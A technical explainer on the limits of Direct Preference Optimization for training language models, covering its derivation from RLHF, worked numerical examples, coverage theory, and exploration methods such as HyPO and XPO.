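# Limits of Direct Preference Optimization: exploration, scale and the missing reward model

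## How DPO works and which limits were open in 2023

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. DPO raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to train on such comparisons. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adoption took a few months while practitioners worked out that DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates. The chat model Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, was the first of many popular models to use DPO or a variant of it.

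DPO drops RLHF's separate network for scoring responses and the loop in which the model writes new responses and learns from their scores. Most doubts about DPO concern what is lost by removing these parts, so this section explains RLHF first.

### The standard pipeline

RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a model to imitate good example responses. The result is a policy, a language model viewed as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x.

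Next, the SFT model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people pick the one they like better. The usual notation is y_w for the preferred response (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser). From these choices developers train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices:

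P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-reward response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this. Training the reward model means finding the reward function r that makes people's actual choices most probable.

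The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the policy towards high scores while a penalty keeps it near its starting point:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π

Here π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, as the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from π. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, the policy could drift toward responses that the reward model scores inaccurately because they are unlike its training data, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

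Text is made of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so a developer cannot optimize this objective by differentiating it directly. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares the score of each sampled response with the reward predicted by another network, the value model or critic. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than predicted and lowers the probability of the others. It also clips each update to keep the new policy close to the one that generated the responses. This requires running four models together (policy, reference, reward model and critic), a setup that *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes as brittle.

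### From reward to policy

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from π. Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise, the average of

log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β

Since r/β is the same as log exp(r/β), it can move into the denominator of the fraction, which gives log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]. The new denominator looks almost like a probability distribution over responses, except that its values do not add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum repairs that. The sum is the partition function:

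Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The repair leaves behind a stray term, −log Z(x), but this depends only on the prompt, the reward and the reference policy, so no choice of π can affect it. What remains is the KL divergence between π and the repaired distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The optimal policy is therefore

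π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose, for example, that only three responses exist, with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimal probabilities are about 18%, 29% and 53%. With β = 0.5, a weaker penalty, they are about 4%, 16% and 80%. The optimal policy reweights the reference policy's probabilities, so a response that starts at zero would stay there whatever its reward. Rafailov and colleagues assume that no such responses exist.

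The formula is no use as a recipe, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But it also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

So anyone who had the optimal policy could read the reward off it, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it:

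P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log[π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

No reward model appears in this line, and neither does the intractable sum. The remaining step is ordinary statistics. Replace the unknown π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and choose its parameters θ to make people's choices as probable as possible. For each pair the DPO loss is

L = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

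and training lowers the average of L over the dataset. The quantity β log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] does the job that the reward did before, and its name is the implicit reward. This is the sense of the 2023 paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. DPO does learn a reward, as Lambert stresses, because the policy itself defines one.

In principle, writing the reward this way does not rule out any useful rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions which differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and that each family of such equivalent functions has exactly one member of the DPO form.

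The derivation is exact only at the optimum. The RLHF objective averages over responses that the policy itself writes, whereas the DPO loss averages over the pairs in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues claim convergence to the right answer only under suitable assumptions about the distribution of the preference data. The connection is even looser short of the optimum because, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, there is no theorem for how much a given fall in the loss raises the expected reward.

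### One pair in numbers

For a given prompt, the reference policy might give the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.04. (Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and have far smaller probabilities, so software adds up logarithms instead.) Training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

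After some training steps, the policy assigns probability 0.03 to the preferred response and 0.02 to the rejected one. The ratios are now 1.5 and 0.5, and their logarithms are 0.405 and −0.693, which differ by 1.099. With β = 1, the implied chance that a person prefers y_w is σ(1.099) = 0.75, and the loss is 0.288. With β = 0.1, the default in the 2023 experiments, the implied chance is only 0.527 and the loss is 0.640. The same shift in probabilities has reduced the loss much less, so training will continue to widen the gap. A small β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference.

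The direction of each step comes from the gradient. Write r̂ for the implicit reward:

∇L = −β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The σ factor in front is a weight that grows as the implicit reward favors the rejected response more. With β = 1, it equals 0.5 at the start of training and 0.25 after the shift above. It would be 0.75 if the policy had moved equally far in the wrong direction. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weight, the model could degenerate.

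DPO can make the preferred response less likely even though the loss pushes its probability up. The same parameters produce both responses, so a step that lowers the probability of one can also lower the other, especially where they share wording. The loss stays the same if both ratios fall by the same factor. Suppose the policy in the example had moved to 0.015 and 0.01 instead of 0.03 and 0.02. The ratios would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the first would still be three times the second, so the loss would not change. But the preferred response would have lost a quarter of its original probability. The pair's total probability would have fallen from 0.06 under the reference policy to 0.025, and the remaining 0.035 would have gone to other responses, which this pair gives no information about.

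This also happens outside the invented example. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that a policy can minimise the loss purely by lowering the probability of rejected responses, and *3D-Properties* (2024) describes how, in ordinary DPO training, both responses tend to lose probability while tokens that appear in neither gain it. Lambert thinks the effect on the finished model is not well known.

### Where the responses and the labels come from

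The original form of DPO is offline, meaning that developers collect a fixed set of preference pairs before training and don't add to it. The pairs may come from the SFT model, as in the derivation, or from an unrelated model whose outputs are already labeled.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, distinguish two mismatches between the preference data and the policy. The model that wrote the pairs may differ from the starting policy, and the policy drifts from its starting point during training. To test for a mismatch, they compared the probabilities that GPT-2 Large gave to its own summaries with those it gave to summaries from a larger model, PaLM 2 S. GPT-2 Large rated the PaLM 2 S summaries as far less probable.

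Online DPO uses the same loss as DPO but trains on responses generated during training. At each step, the current policy writes two or more responses to a prompt, a judge picks a better and a worse one, and the policy takes a DPO step on that pair. People are too slow and expensive to act as the judge, so researchers automate it. Guo and colleagues prompted a large language model to choose. For everyday requests, Lanchantin and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. For mathematics, they used a program that checks the final answer and paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one.

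Iterative DPO lies between offline and online DPO. The policy trains on a whole batch of preference pairs, then generates new responses, which are labeled for the next round. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the whole range with one parameter, s, the number of training steps between updates to the model that generates the responses. DPO is fully online when s = 1 and offline when s is infinite. They also tested s = 5, 10 and 100, which they call semi-online.

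The literature uses the term "on-policy" somewhat inconsistently. On-policy data are responses from the model being trained. *BPO* (2024) warns that online training need not be on-policy, since a method can learn during training from responses that an earlier version of the policy wrote. Iterative DPO does this within each round. Guo and colleagues list it as on-policy in their comparison of methods, although they define data from previous versions of the policy as off-policy.

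PPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are both online by design. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), by a team at the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, which drops PPO's critic. The policy generates a group of responses to each question (64 in the DeepSeek experiments), and each response gets a reward. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four responses get a reward of 1 and two get 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO then raises the probability of the first two and lowers that of the others, with clipping as in PPO and a KL penalty in the loss. When every response in the group gets the same reward, all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. DPO has the same problem when a checker labels the responses, since each pair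 needs one right answer and one wrong one.

| Method | Source of the responses | Source of the labels or scores |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | A fixed dataset, from the SFT model or another model | People or an AI judge, before training |
| Iterative DPO | The policy as it stood at the start of the round | Reward model, AI judge or answer checker, between rounds |
| Online DPO | The current policy, at every step | Reward model, AI judge or answer checker, during training |
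| PPO | The current policy, or one a few updates old | Reward model or answer checker, plus a critic's estimate |
| GRPO | The current policy, a group for each prompt | Reward model or answer checker, relative to the group's average |

Online DPO with a reward model requires the separate network that DPO was meant to make unnecessary. Guo and colleagues observe that this network has a mismatch of its own, because it was trained on old pairs but must score responses from a policy that has since changed. Fresh sampling is also weaker than deliberate exploration. In their basic form, all the online methods in the table learn from whatever the current policy produces and do not search for responses it would rarely give.

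### What the 2023 experiments covered

Rafailov and colleagues tested offline DPO on three tasks. In the simplest, GPT-2-large continued the opening words of a film review to make the review positive, and a sentiment classifier replaced human judges. The SFT model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which were paired in all six combinations and labelled using the classifier's scores. Because the classifier defined the true reward, the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence.

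The other two tasks used human preferences. In one, GPT-J, the study's largest model at 6 billion parameters, was trained to summarize Reddit posts. In the other, Pythia-2.8B was trained to write single replies in a dialogue, using 170,000 conversations from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 judged the results, and a small human study suggested that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. On the Reddit summaries, DPO's win rate was slightly higher than PPO's.

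Neither human preference dataset contained outputs of the model being trained. The Reddit pairs came from a different SFT model with similar training, and the dialogue pairs came from a large model of unknown identity. No SFT model was available for the dialogue data, so the researchers made one by fine-tuning Pythia on the preferred replies, a step they recommend for narrowing the distance between the reference policy and the data. DPO's first experiments therefore already had a gap between the preference pairs and the policy.

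The paper ends with open questions. One is how a DPO policy behaves on unfamiliar inputs compared with a policy that learned from an explicit reward model. The only evidence was a test in which the Reddit-trained models summarised news articles. DPO again did better than PPO, but Rafailov and colleagues called for a more comprehensive study. They also asked whether a DPO policy could label its own responses, which would let it train on prompts without preference data, as PPO does.

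"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" (2023) left open how DPO is affected by over-optimisation, in which a policy's measured reward keeps rising while its responses get worse. The paper reported a slight drop in quality late in the dialogue training but could not say whether over-optimisation was the cause. It tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and left models orders of magnitude larger to future work. It also found that GPT-4's verdicts shifted with the wording of the judging prompt, which is a reason to treat small differences in the win rates with some care.

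That list does not include exploration or translation. The paper mentions translation only as a field where others had already used human preferences to improve models.

### Three questions

The doubts that have followed DPO since 2023 overlap with its authors' list without matching it.

One limit concerns exploration. PPO scores responses that the policy generates, so a response that is in no dataset can turn up by chance, earn a high reward and become more common. Offline DPO trains on a fixed dataset, so it gets no feedback on such a response. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* says that DPO may be less effective at exploring diverse outputs. This leaves the question of whether DPO settles on a poor policy because it never tries responses outside its data, and if so, under what conditions.

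The original DPO experiments covered sentiment, short summaries and single replies, where each prompt has many acceptable answers, and used models of up to 6 billion parameters, a modest size even in 2023. They left open whether DPO still works on much larger models, and on a task such as machine translation, where a response has to be faithful to a source text.

The remaining question is how much DPO loses by going without a reward model, and whether the reward implicit in the policy can take its place. DPO aims for the policy π*, but its training pairs come from elsewhere, and without a reward model it cannot estimate which responses π* would give. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), published a few months after DPO, describes a way to draw pairs from an estimate of π*, but the method needs a reward model.

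## Proofs about responses the preference data never shows

When a preference pair loses probability during training, as in the numerical example above, other responses gain it, and the DPO loss does not limit which ones. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem to an example with three responses and no prompt.

The reference policy gives probability 0.5 to y1, 0.5 to y2 and 0 to y3. The dataset is a single pair in which y1 was preferred to y2. If the trained policy gives y1 probability a and y2 probability b, the reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss becomes log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b = 0 and a is positive, however small a is. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimises the loss as well as (1, 0, 0), although it puts 90% of its probability on a response that nobody has rated and that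 the reference policy never gives. PPO cannot reach this policy, because the optimal policy under the RLHF objective gives y3 zero probability.

Xu and colleagues prove that the policies PPO can produce from a preference dataset are a proper subset of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. If a reward model fits the pairs as well as possible, the implicit reward of its optimal policy equals that reward model, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The policy's DPO loss therefore equals the reward model's loss, which is as low as possible. So DPO can also exploit any flaw in a reward model that PPO could exploit. The subset is proper because the three-response example includes a policy that minimises the DPO loss but that PPO cannot produce.

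The theorem assumes that the loss is minimised exactly and that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Its second half also requires a response with a reference probability of exactly zero, but language models give every token at least a tiny probability. Without such zeros, and with no restriction on the reward model, the two sets of policies are the same, because any policy that minimises the DPO loss defines a reward function that fits the pairs equally well, and PPO with that reward function would lead back to the same policy. The practical question is whether training a reward model would ever produce such a function.

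### The example without zeros

Suppose the reference policy gives responses y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, β = 1, and people prefer y1 to y2 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, y1's reward is then 1.10 higher than y2's. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy makes y1 three times as likely as y2, regardless of the probability it gives y3.

An explicit reward model must assign y3 some score, and the scores determine the optimal policy. The last column below gives the value of the RLHF objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, assuming the true reward of both y2 and y3 is 0.

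| Policy | y1 | y2 | y3 | DPO loss | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.49 |
| Explicit reward, y3 scored the same as y2 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.562 | 0.64 |
| Explicit reward, y3 wrongly scored 2 above y2 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.562 | 0.35 |
| Another minimum of the DPO loss | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.90 | 0.562 | −1.69 |

The wrong score produces a policy worse than the one training started from, but far less harmful than the one in the last row. RLHF would produce the latter only if the reward model scored y3 about 5.1 above y2.

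Developers commonly clip or normalise reward model scores, which usually limits the size of such errors. PPO also computes the KL penalty on samples from the current policy. If the policy starts to favour y3, y3 appears among the samples, and each time the penalty lowers its reward by β log[π(y3) / π_ref(y3)]. Offline DPO has the same ratio in its formula but evaluates it only for responses in the dataset.

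*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) bounds the KL divergence between the optimal RLHF policy and the reference policy. Suppose every score lies between −R′ and R′. The optimal policy for those scores must do at least as well on the RLHF objective as the reference policy, which has no KL penalty. The optimal policy's average score can be at most 2R′ higher than the reference policy's, so its penalty can be at most 2R′. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, so the divergence is at most 2R′/β.

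This limit is loose when β is small. Xu and colleagues clipped their reward scores at 20 and set β to 0.1, which allows a KL divergence of 400. In the three-response case with β = 0.1, if a reward model overestimates the reward of y3 by only 2, the optimal policy puts more than 99.9% of its probability on y3. An explicit reward model therefore protects against unseen responses only if its errors are small compared with β, or if training stops well before the optimum.

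### Where gradient descent ends up

These results concern the set of policies that minimise the loss, but training starts at the reference policy and moves in small steps, so it might never reach the bad ones.

This objection is right in the example if each response has its own adjustable score, or logit, which the softmax function converts into a probability. A gradient step on the DPO loss raises the logit of y1, lowers that of y2 by the same amount, and leaves that of y3 unchanged. When y1 becomes three times as likely as y2, the probabilities of the three responses are about 0.68, 0.23 and 0.09, and the RLHF objective is 0.63, almost the best possible. In the original version, where the probability of y3 starts at zero, it would stay at zero.

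The same procedure can make the unseen response y3 more likely when the preferred response y1 starts out rarer than the rejected response y2. With reference probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10 for y1, y2 and y3, the probability of y3 rises to about 0.15 because y2 loses more probability than y1 gains.

Language models do not have a separate logit for each response, and a step that favours one response also favours others like it. For example, suppose a policy can adjust only how strongly it favours length, and y2, y1 and y3 have lengths of 1, 2 and 3. Starting from the reference policy (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), it can reach the 3 to 1 ratio of y1 to y2 only by favouring longer responses, which raises the probability of y3 from 0.10 to 0.33.

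Xu and colleagues trained small neural networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses, in which each prompt had a different best response. The preference data covered only some of the pairs for each prompt. After DPO training, some responses missing from the data were more probable than under the reference policy, and one had risen from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated unseen responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the optimal policy. The DPO result shows that gradient descent does not always avoid the problem, but the increase stopped far short of 90%, and an experiment this small cannot show how often the same thing happens in a language model.

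Two simulations by Song and colleagues help explain when the drift does harm. In the first, 16 numerical features described each of 100 responses, and both the true reward and the policy's logits were weighted sums of these features. The 10,000 preference pairs covered 50 of the responses, not including the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data and raised that of the unseen best response. DPO had learned which features raised the reward and applied this correctly to a response it had no data on.

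The second simulation had 500 responses with no features in common, and the pairs covered half of them. The other half gained probability on average under DPO, although the data contained no information about their quality. Combining separate logits, a uniform starting policy and plain gradient descent would have lowered their probability instead, so the size and even the direction of the drift depend on details of the set-up. A language model is closer to the first simulation, but nothing guarantees that the features it learns from the pairs are the ones that people valued.

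### Global and partial coverage

Reinforcement learning theorists measure this kind of risk by coverage, which is how well the data distribution includes the responses other policies would give. Song and colleagues assume the preference pairs came from the reference policy, π_ref. For any other policy π, they take the largest value of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over all prompts x and responses y. A large value means π gives some response much more often than π_ref does, so the data would rarely include that response.

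Global coverage holds if one constant, C_glo, caps this ratio for every possible policy. One possible policy always gives the reference policy's rarest response, so C_glo must be at least 1 divided by that response's probability. In the example with reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, that minimum is 10. Partial coverage requires a cap, C_ε, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ε.

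Song and colleagues object to the earlier counterexample because it lets the implicit reward be wrong by any amount, and because y1 always beats y2, which under the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. They make assumptions more favorable to DPO. They assume that the true reward has a finite range and that, on responses drawn from the reference policy, the average squared difference between the implicit and true rewards is at most ε_dpo. Even so, they prove that if global coverage fails, some policy that meets this error bound has an RLHF objective of minus infinity.

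The construction again uses three responses, with y3 at a reference probability of zero. It starts from the optimal policy, whose implicit rewards for y1 and y2 are correct, and lowers both rewards by √ε_dpo. The squared error is then ε_dpo, which is allowed. But the probabilities of y1 and y2 now add up to exp(−√ε_dpo/β) instead of 1. If √ε_dpo = 0.01 and β = 0.1, they add up to about 0.905. The remaining 9.5% goes to y3, which makes the KL penalty infinite.

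If global coverage holds, DPO's shortfall from the best achievable objective is at most a constant times C_glo √ε_dpo. For RLHF, Song and colleagues assume equal accuracy on the reference policy's responses and a learned reward that stays between −R′ and R′. RLHF's shortfall is then at most a constant times C_ε √ε_reward, where ε = 2R′/β is the KL bound from before. Since C_ε is never larger than C_glo, the RLHF guarantee is never worse than DPO's and may be much better.

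Language models technically satisfy global coverage, because no response has a probability of exactly zero, and so the objective cannot reach minus infinity. But the guarantee for DPO is vacuous because C_glo is so large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens each, which makes C_glo at least 10^470. Partial coverage is a weaker condition, but C_ε can be enormous too. Song and colleagues calculate that for a response to which π gives probability p, the ratio can be as large as exp(ε/p). They have to assume that C_ε is reasonably small, because a bound on the KL divergence does not ensure it. Clipping meets the condition on the learned reward. The condition on where the pairs came from often fails, as it did for both human preference datasets in the original DPO experiments.

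The theorems suggest a remedy that needs no reward model. Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on unlabeled responses sampled from the current policy. They first tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. Compared with DPO, HyPO reduced a 2.8-billion-parameter model's KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with an AI judge. Its length-corrected win rate was 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO.

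HyPO still did worse than PPO on the summaries. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory does not explain all of PPO's advantage, and suggest that a learned reward function may generalise better.

### When sampling from the policy is not enough

The failures described so far happen when a bad response gains probability without anyone checking it. A policy can also fail because a good response never comes up. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO can fail to fix this second problem, even though it collects new preferences on responses the current policy generates.

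Their setting has two possible responses and no prompt. They show that for any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy with which online DPO has a constant chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best objective value throughout the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is only 6 rounds at β = 0.05, but about 134,000 at β = 0.01 and about 36 billion at β = 0.005.

This is because a small β makes the optimal policy very different from the reference policy, but sampling still starts from the reference policy. Suppose β = 0.05 and the better of two responses has a reward advantage of 1 but a reference probability of only 0.000045. The optimal policy would choose it more than 99.99% of the time. Online DPO draws two responses per round, so the better response would take about 11,000 rounds on average to appear. Until then, both responses in each pair are the same, so the policy learns nothing.

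Offline and iterative DPO fail in the same way, and Xie and colleagues point out that standard RLHF with PPO does too. Leaving out the reward model is therefore not the cause. Every method that depends on the current policy happening to produce a good response has this weakness.

The proposition describes a worst case, with a specially chosen reference policy and two responses that have nothing in common. In a language model, training on easier problems can make the answer to a harder one more likely before anyone has sampled it. But the basic condition is realistic, because a model may well give a correct proof of a difficult theorem a probability too small for any feasible amount of sampling to find it.

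Xie and colleagues' remedy is called XPO. In each round the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other. A judge labels the pair, which joins all the earlier ones, and the next policy minimises

DPO loss on all pairs so far + α Σ log π(ỹ)

where the sum runs over the responses ỹ that the reference policy wrote, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Minimising the second term means making the reference policy's own responses less likely. The probability has to go elsewhere, and so the policy tries responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

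This is a form of optimism in the face of uncertainty, a standard principle for exploration. A learner that acts on the most favourable view consistent with its data is either right and collects a high reward, or wrong and gains useful information. The formula for the reward in terms of the optimal policy, r = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x), connects this principle to the bonus. The term β log Z(x) is the highest value of the RLHF objective that any policy can reach on that prompt. For a response with a given reward, a lower π*(y|x) means a higher β log Z(x). By lowering the probability of familiar responses, XPO in effect raises the policy's estimate of how well it could do.

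In the two-response case, the DPO loss does not favour either response until the rare one appears, so only XPO's bonus moves the policy towards it. Once a judge has compared the two, the DPO loss determines whether the policy keeps the new response or suppresses it. The bonus causes the same drift towards unrated responses that makes offline DPO risky, but in XPO the next round's labels can correct it.

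Xie and colleagues prove that XPO gets within ε of the best value of the objective after a number of rounds proportional to C_cov log|Π| / ε², up to logarithmic factors and terms that depend on the range of the rewards. This bound no longer has the exponential dependence on 1/β. |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. C_cov, the coverability, is the coverage that the best possible data distribution would provide, whereas the earlier constants depend on the coverage that the reference policy provides. With two responses, C_cov is at most 2, because an even mixture gives each response a probability of 50%.

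The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The optimal policy is among those the network can represent. This is plausible for a large model, but nobody can check it.
- No policy under consideration has a log-ratio log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] larger in size than V_max/β, for some fixed V_max. Developers can measure and control this.
- Training finds the exact minimum in every round. The bonus makes the objective non-convex even for simple policies, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to optimise as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

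The theorem also does not establish that C_cov is small for language. In general, C_cov can be as large as the number of possible responses. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R_max), where R_max is the range of the total reward. With a range of 5, this factor is about 22,000.

Xie and colleagues tested the method by adding the bonus to three rounds of iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 29.4% with the bonus and 27.3% without it. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 76.0% with the bonus and 72.9% without it. Xie and colleagues warn that runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points on the chat benchmarks, so those two gains may be noise, and the test supports the theorem only weakly.

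Exploration requires new labels, but most developers already have old preference pairs. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces HPO, which runs XPO and mixes a sample of these old pairs into the training data in every round. This leaves less to explore with the bonus. HPO is a different method from Song and colleagues' similarly named HyPO.

Bose and colleagues prove that when d features determine the rewards, any purely offline or purely online method with n labelled pairs falls short of the optimal policy by order √(d²/n) in the worst case. HPO's shortfall after T online rounds is of order √(d · d_hyb/T), where d_hyb is the number of directions in feature space that the old pairs cover poorly. If the old pairs cover 75 of 100 directions well, the shortfall is half as large, so HPO needs a quarter as many new labels to do equally well.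 The old pairs do not have to contain any of the optimal policy's responses, because poor responses can also show how much a feature matters.

The comparison leaves out a factor in HPO's bound that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. It also assumes that rewards are exactly linear in known features, and no one has such features for text. Bose and colleagues tested HPO only in a simulation with 500 responses and a 100-parameter reward, not on a language model. HPO came closer to the optimum than offline or online DPO did with the same total number of pairs.

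### How sampling can improve its own coverage

The XPO result shows that ordinary online DPO can need exponentially many samples, but it doesn't explain why developers so often find that online DPO works better than offline DPO. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, argue that this happens because coverage improves during training. The first batch of pairs moves the policy a little closer to the optimal one. The improved policy then gives the important responses more often, so the next batch is more informative and the next step is more accurate.

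Kim and colleagues analyse iterative DPO that trains on n new pairs in each round and keeps the original model as the reference policy throughout. Let r_k be the distance between the policy's parameters and the optimal ones after k rounds, and let C(r) be the worst coverage of the optimal policy by any policy within distance r of it. They prove that r_{k+1}² is at most proportional to C(r_k)/n. A smaller distance improves coverage, which reduces the distance further in the next round. If n exceeds a threshold set by the starting coverage, the distance shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

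They prove that any offline method needs at least on the order of C/ε² pairs sampled from the starting policy to guarantee an error of ε. On-policy DPO needs about C · log(R/ε) or R²/ε² pairs, whichever is larger, where R is the maximum distance to the optimal parameters. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 1,000,000 pairs offline and 39,000 on-policy. These figures leave out constants and factors for the number of features, and the constants alone are in the thousands in the proof of the on-policy result.

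The lower bound applies to every method whose only information about preferences comes from the fixed pairs, including PPO with a reward model trained once on those pairs. PPO samples new responses, but to avoid the bound it would also need new preference labels on those responses.

A fixed dataset can still be a good one. If another model wrote the pairs, the relevant C is that model's coverage of the optimal policy, which may be better than the starting policy's. Kim and colleagues also construct a fixed distribution of prompts and responses that makes the pairs informative about every response at once. When half of each batch comes from this distribution and half from the current policy, two rounds are enough, regardless of the starting coverage. Computing the distribution requires a separate calculation for every prompt over all its possible responses, which is infeasible for free text.

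The two papers on online DPO agree where they overlap. On-policy DPO still needs a first batch of roughly C pairs before it learns anything, and C can be exponentially large. Xie and colleagues' proposition is about this requirement. Kim and colleagues show that after the first batch, on-policy sampling needs only a few more, while an offline learner needs a growing multiple of C pairs as the target error shrinks.

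Their assumptions are stricter than those for XPO. The policy must be a softmax over weighted sums of fixed features, whereas a language model's features change as it trains. The optimal policy must belong to this class and must vary its responses along every feature. The judge's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward exactly. If the judge were biased, the policy would learn the judge's preferences instead, just as quickly. The mechanism seems likely to carry over to language models, since it requires only that a better policy writes more informative responses, but the rates are not predictions for them.

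### Caution without knowing who wrote the data

A developer who has only a fixed dataset can still ask for a more modest guarantee, that DPO will do as well as any policy the data cover properly. Ordinary DPO lacks this guarantee because its results depend on how well the data cover every policy. A single badly covered policy can therefore spoil the result, which is how a theorist would describe over-optimisation.

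A version of the first example shows the difference. Suppose the dataset contains y1 and y2 equally often and never y3. A standard measure of how well the data covers a policy π is the sum of π(y)² / π_data(y) over all responses, where π_data is the distribution that produced the data. The sum is 1.25 for the policy (0.75, 0.25, 0), close to the minimum of 1, and infinite for a policy that always gives y3. A cautious method should be able to perform as well as the first policy even though the data doesn't cover the second.

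Two methods from 2024 achieve this. χ²PO adds a stronger penalty for departing from the reference policy, and DPO+SFT adds an imitation term to the loss. Their proofs require the developer to know π_data or to have a policy close to it. This requirement isn't met for common datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses were written by a mixture of models including GPT-4. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement.

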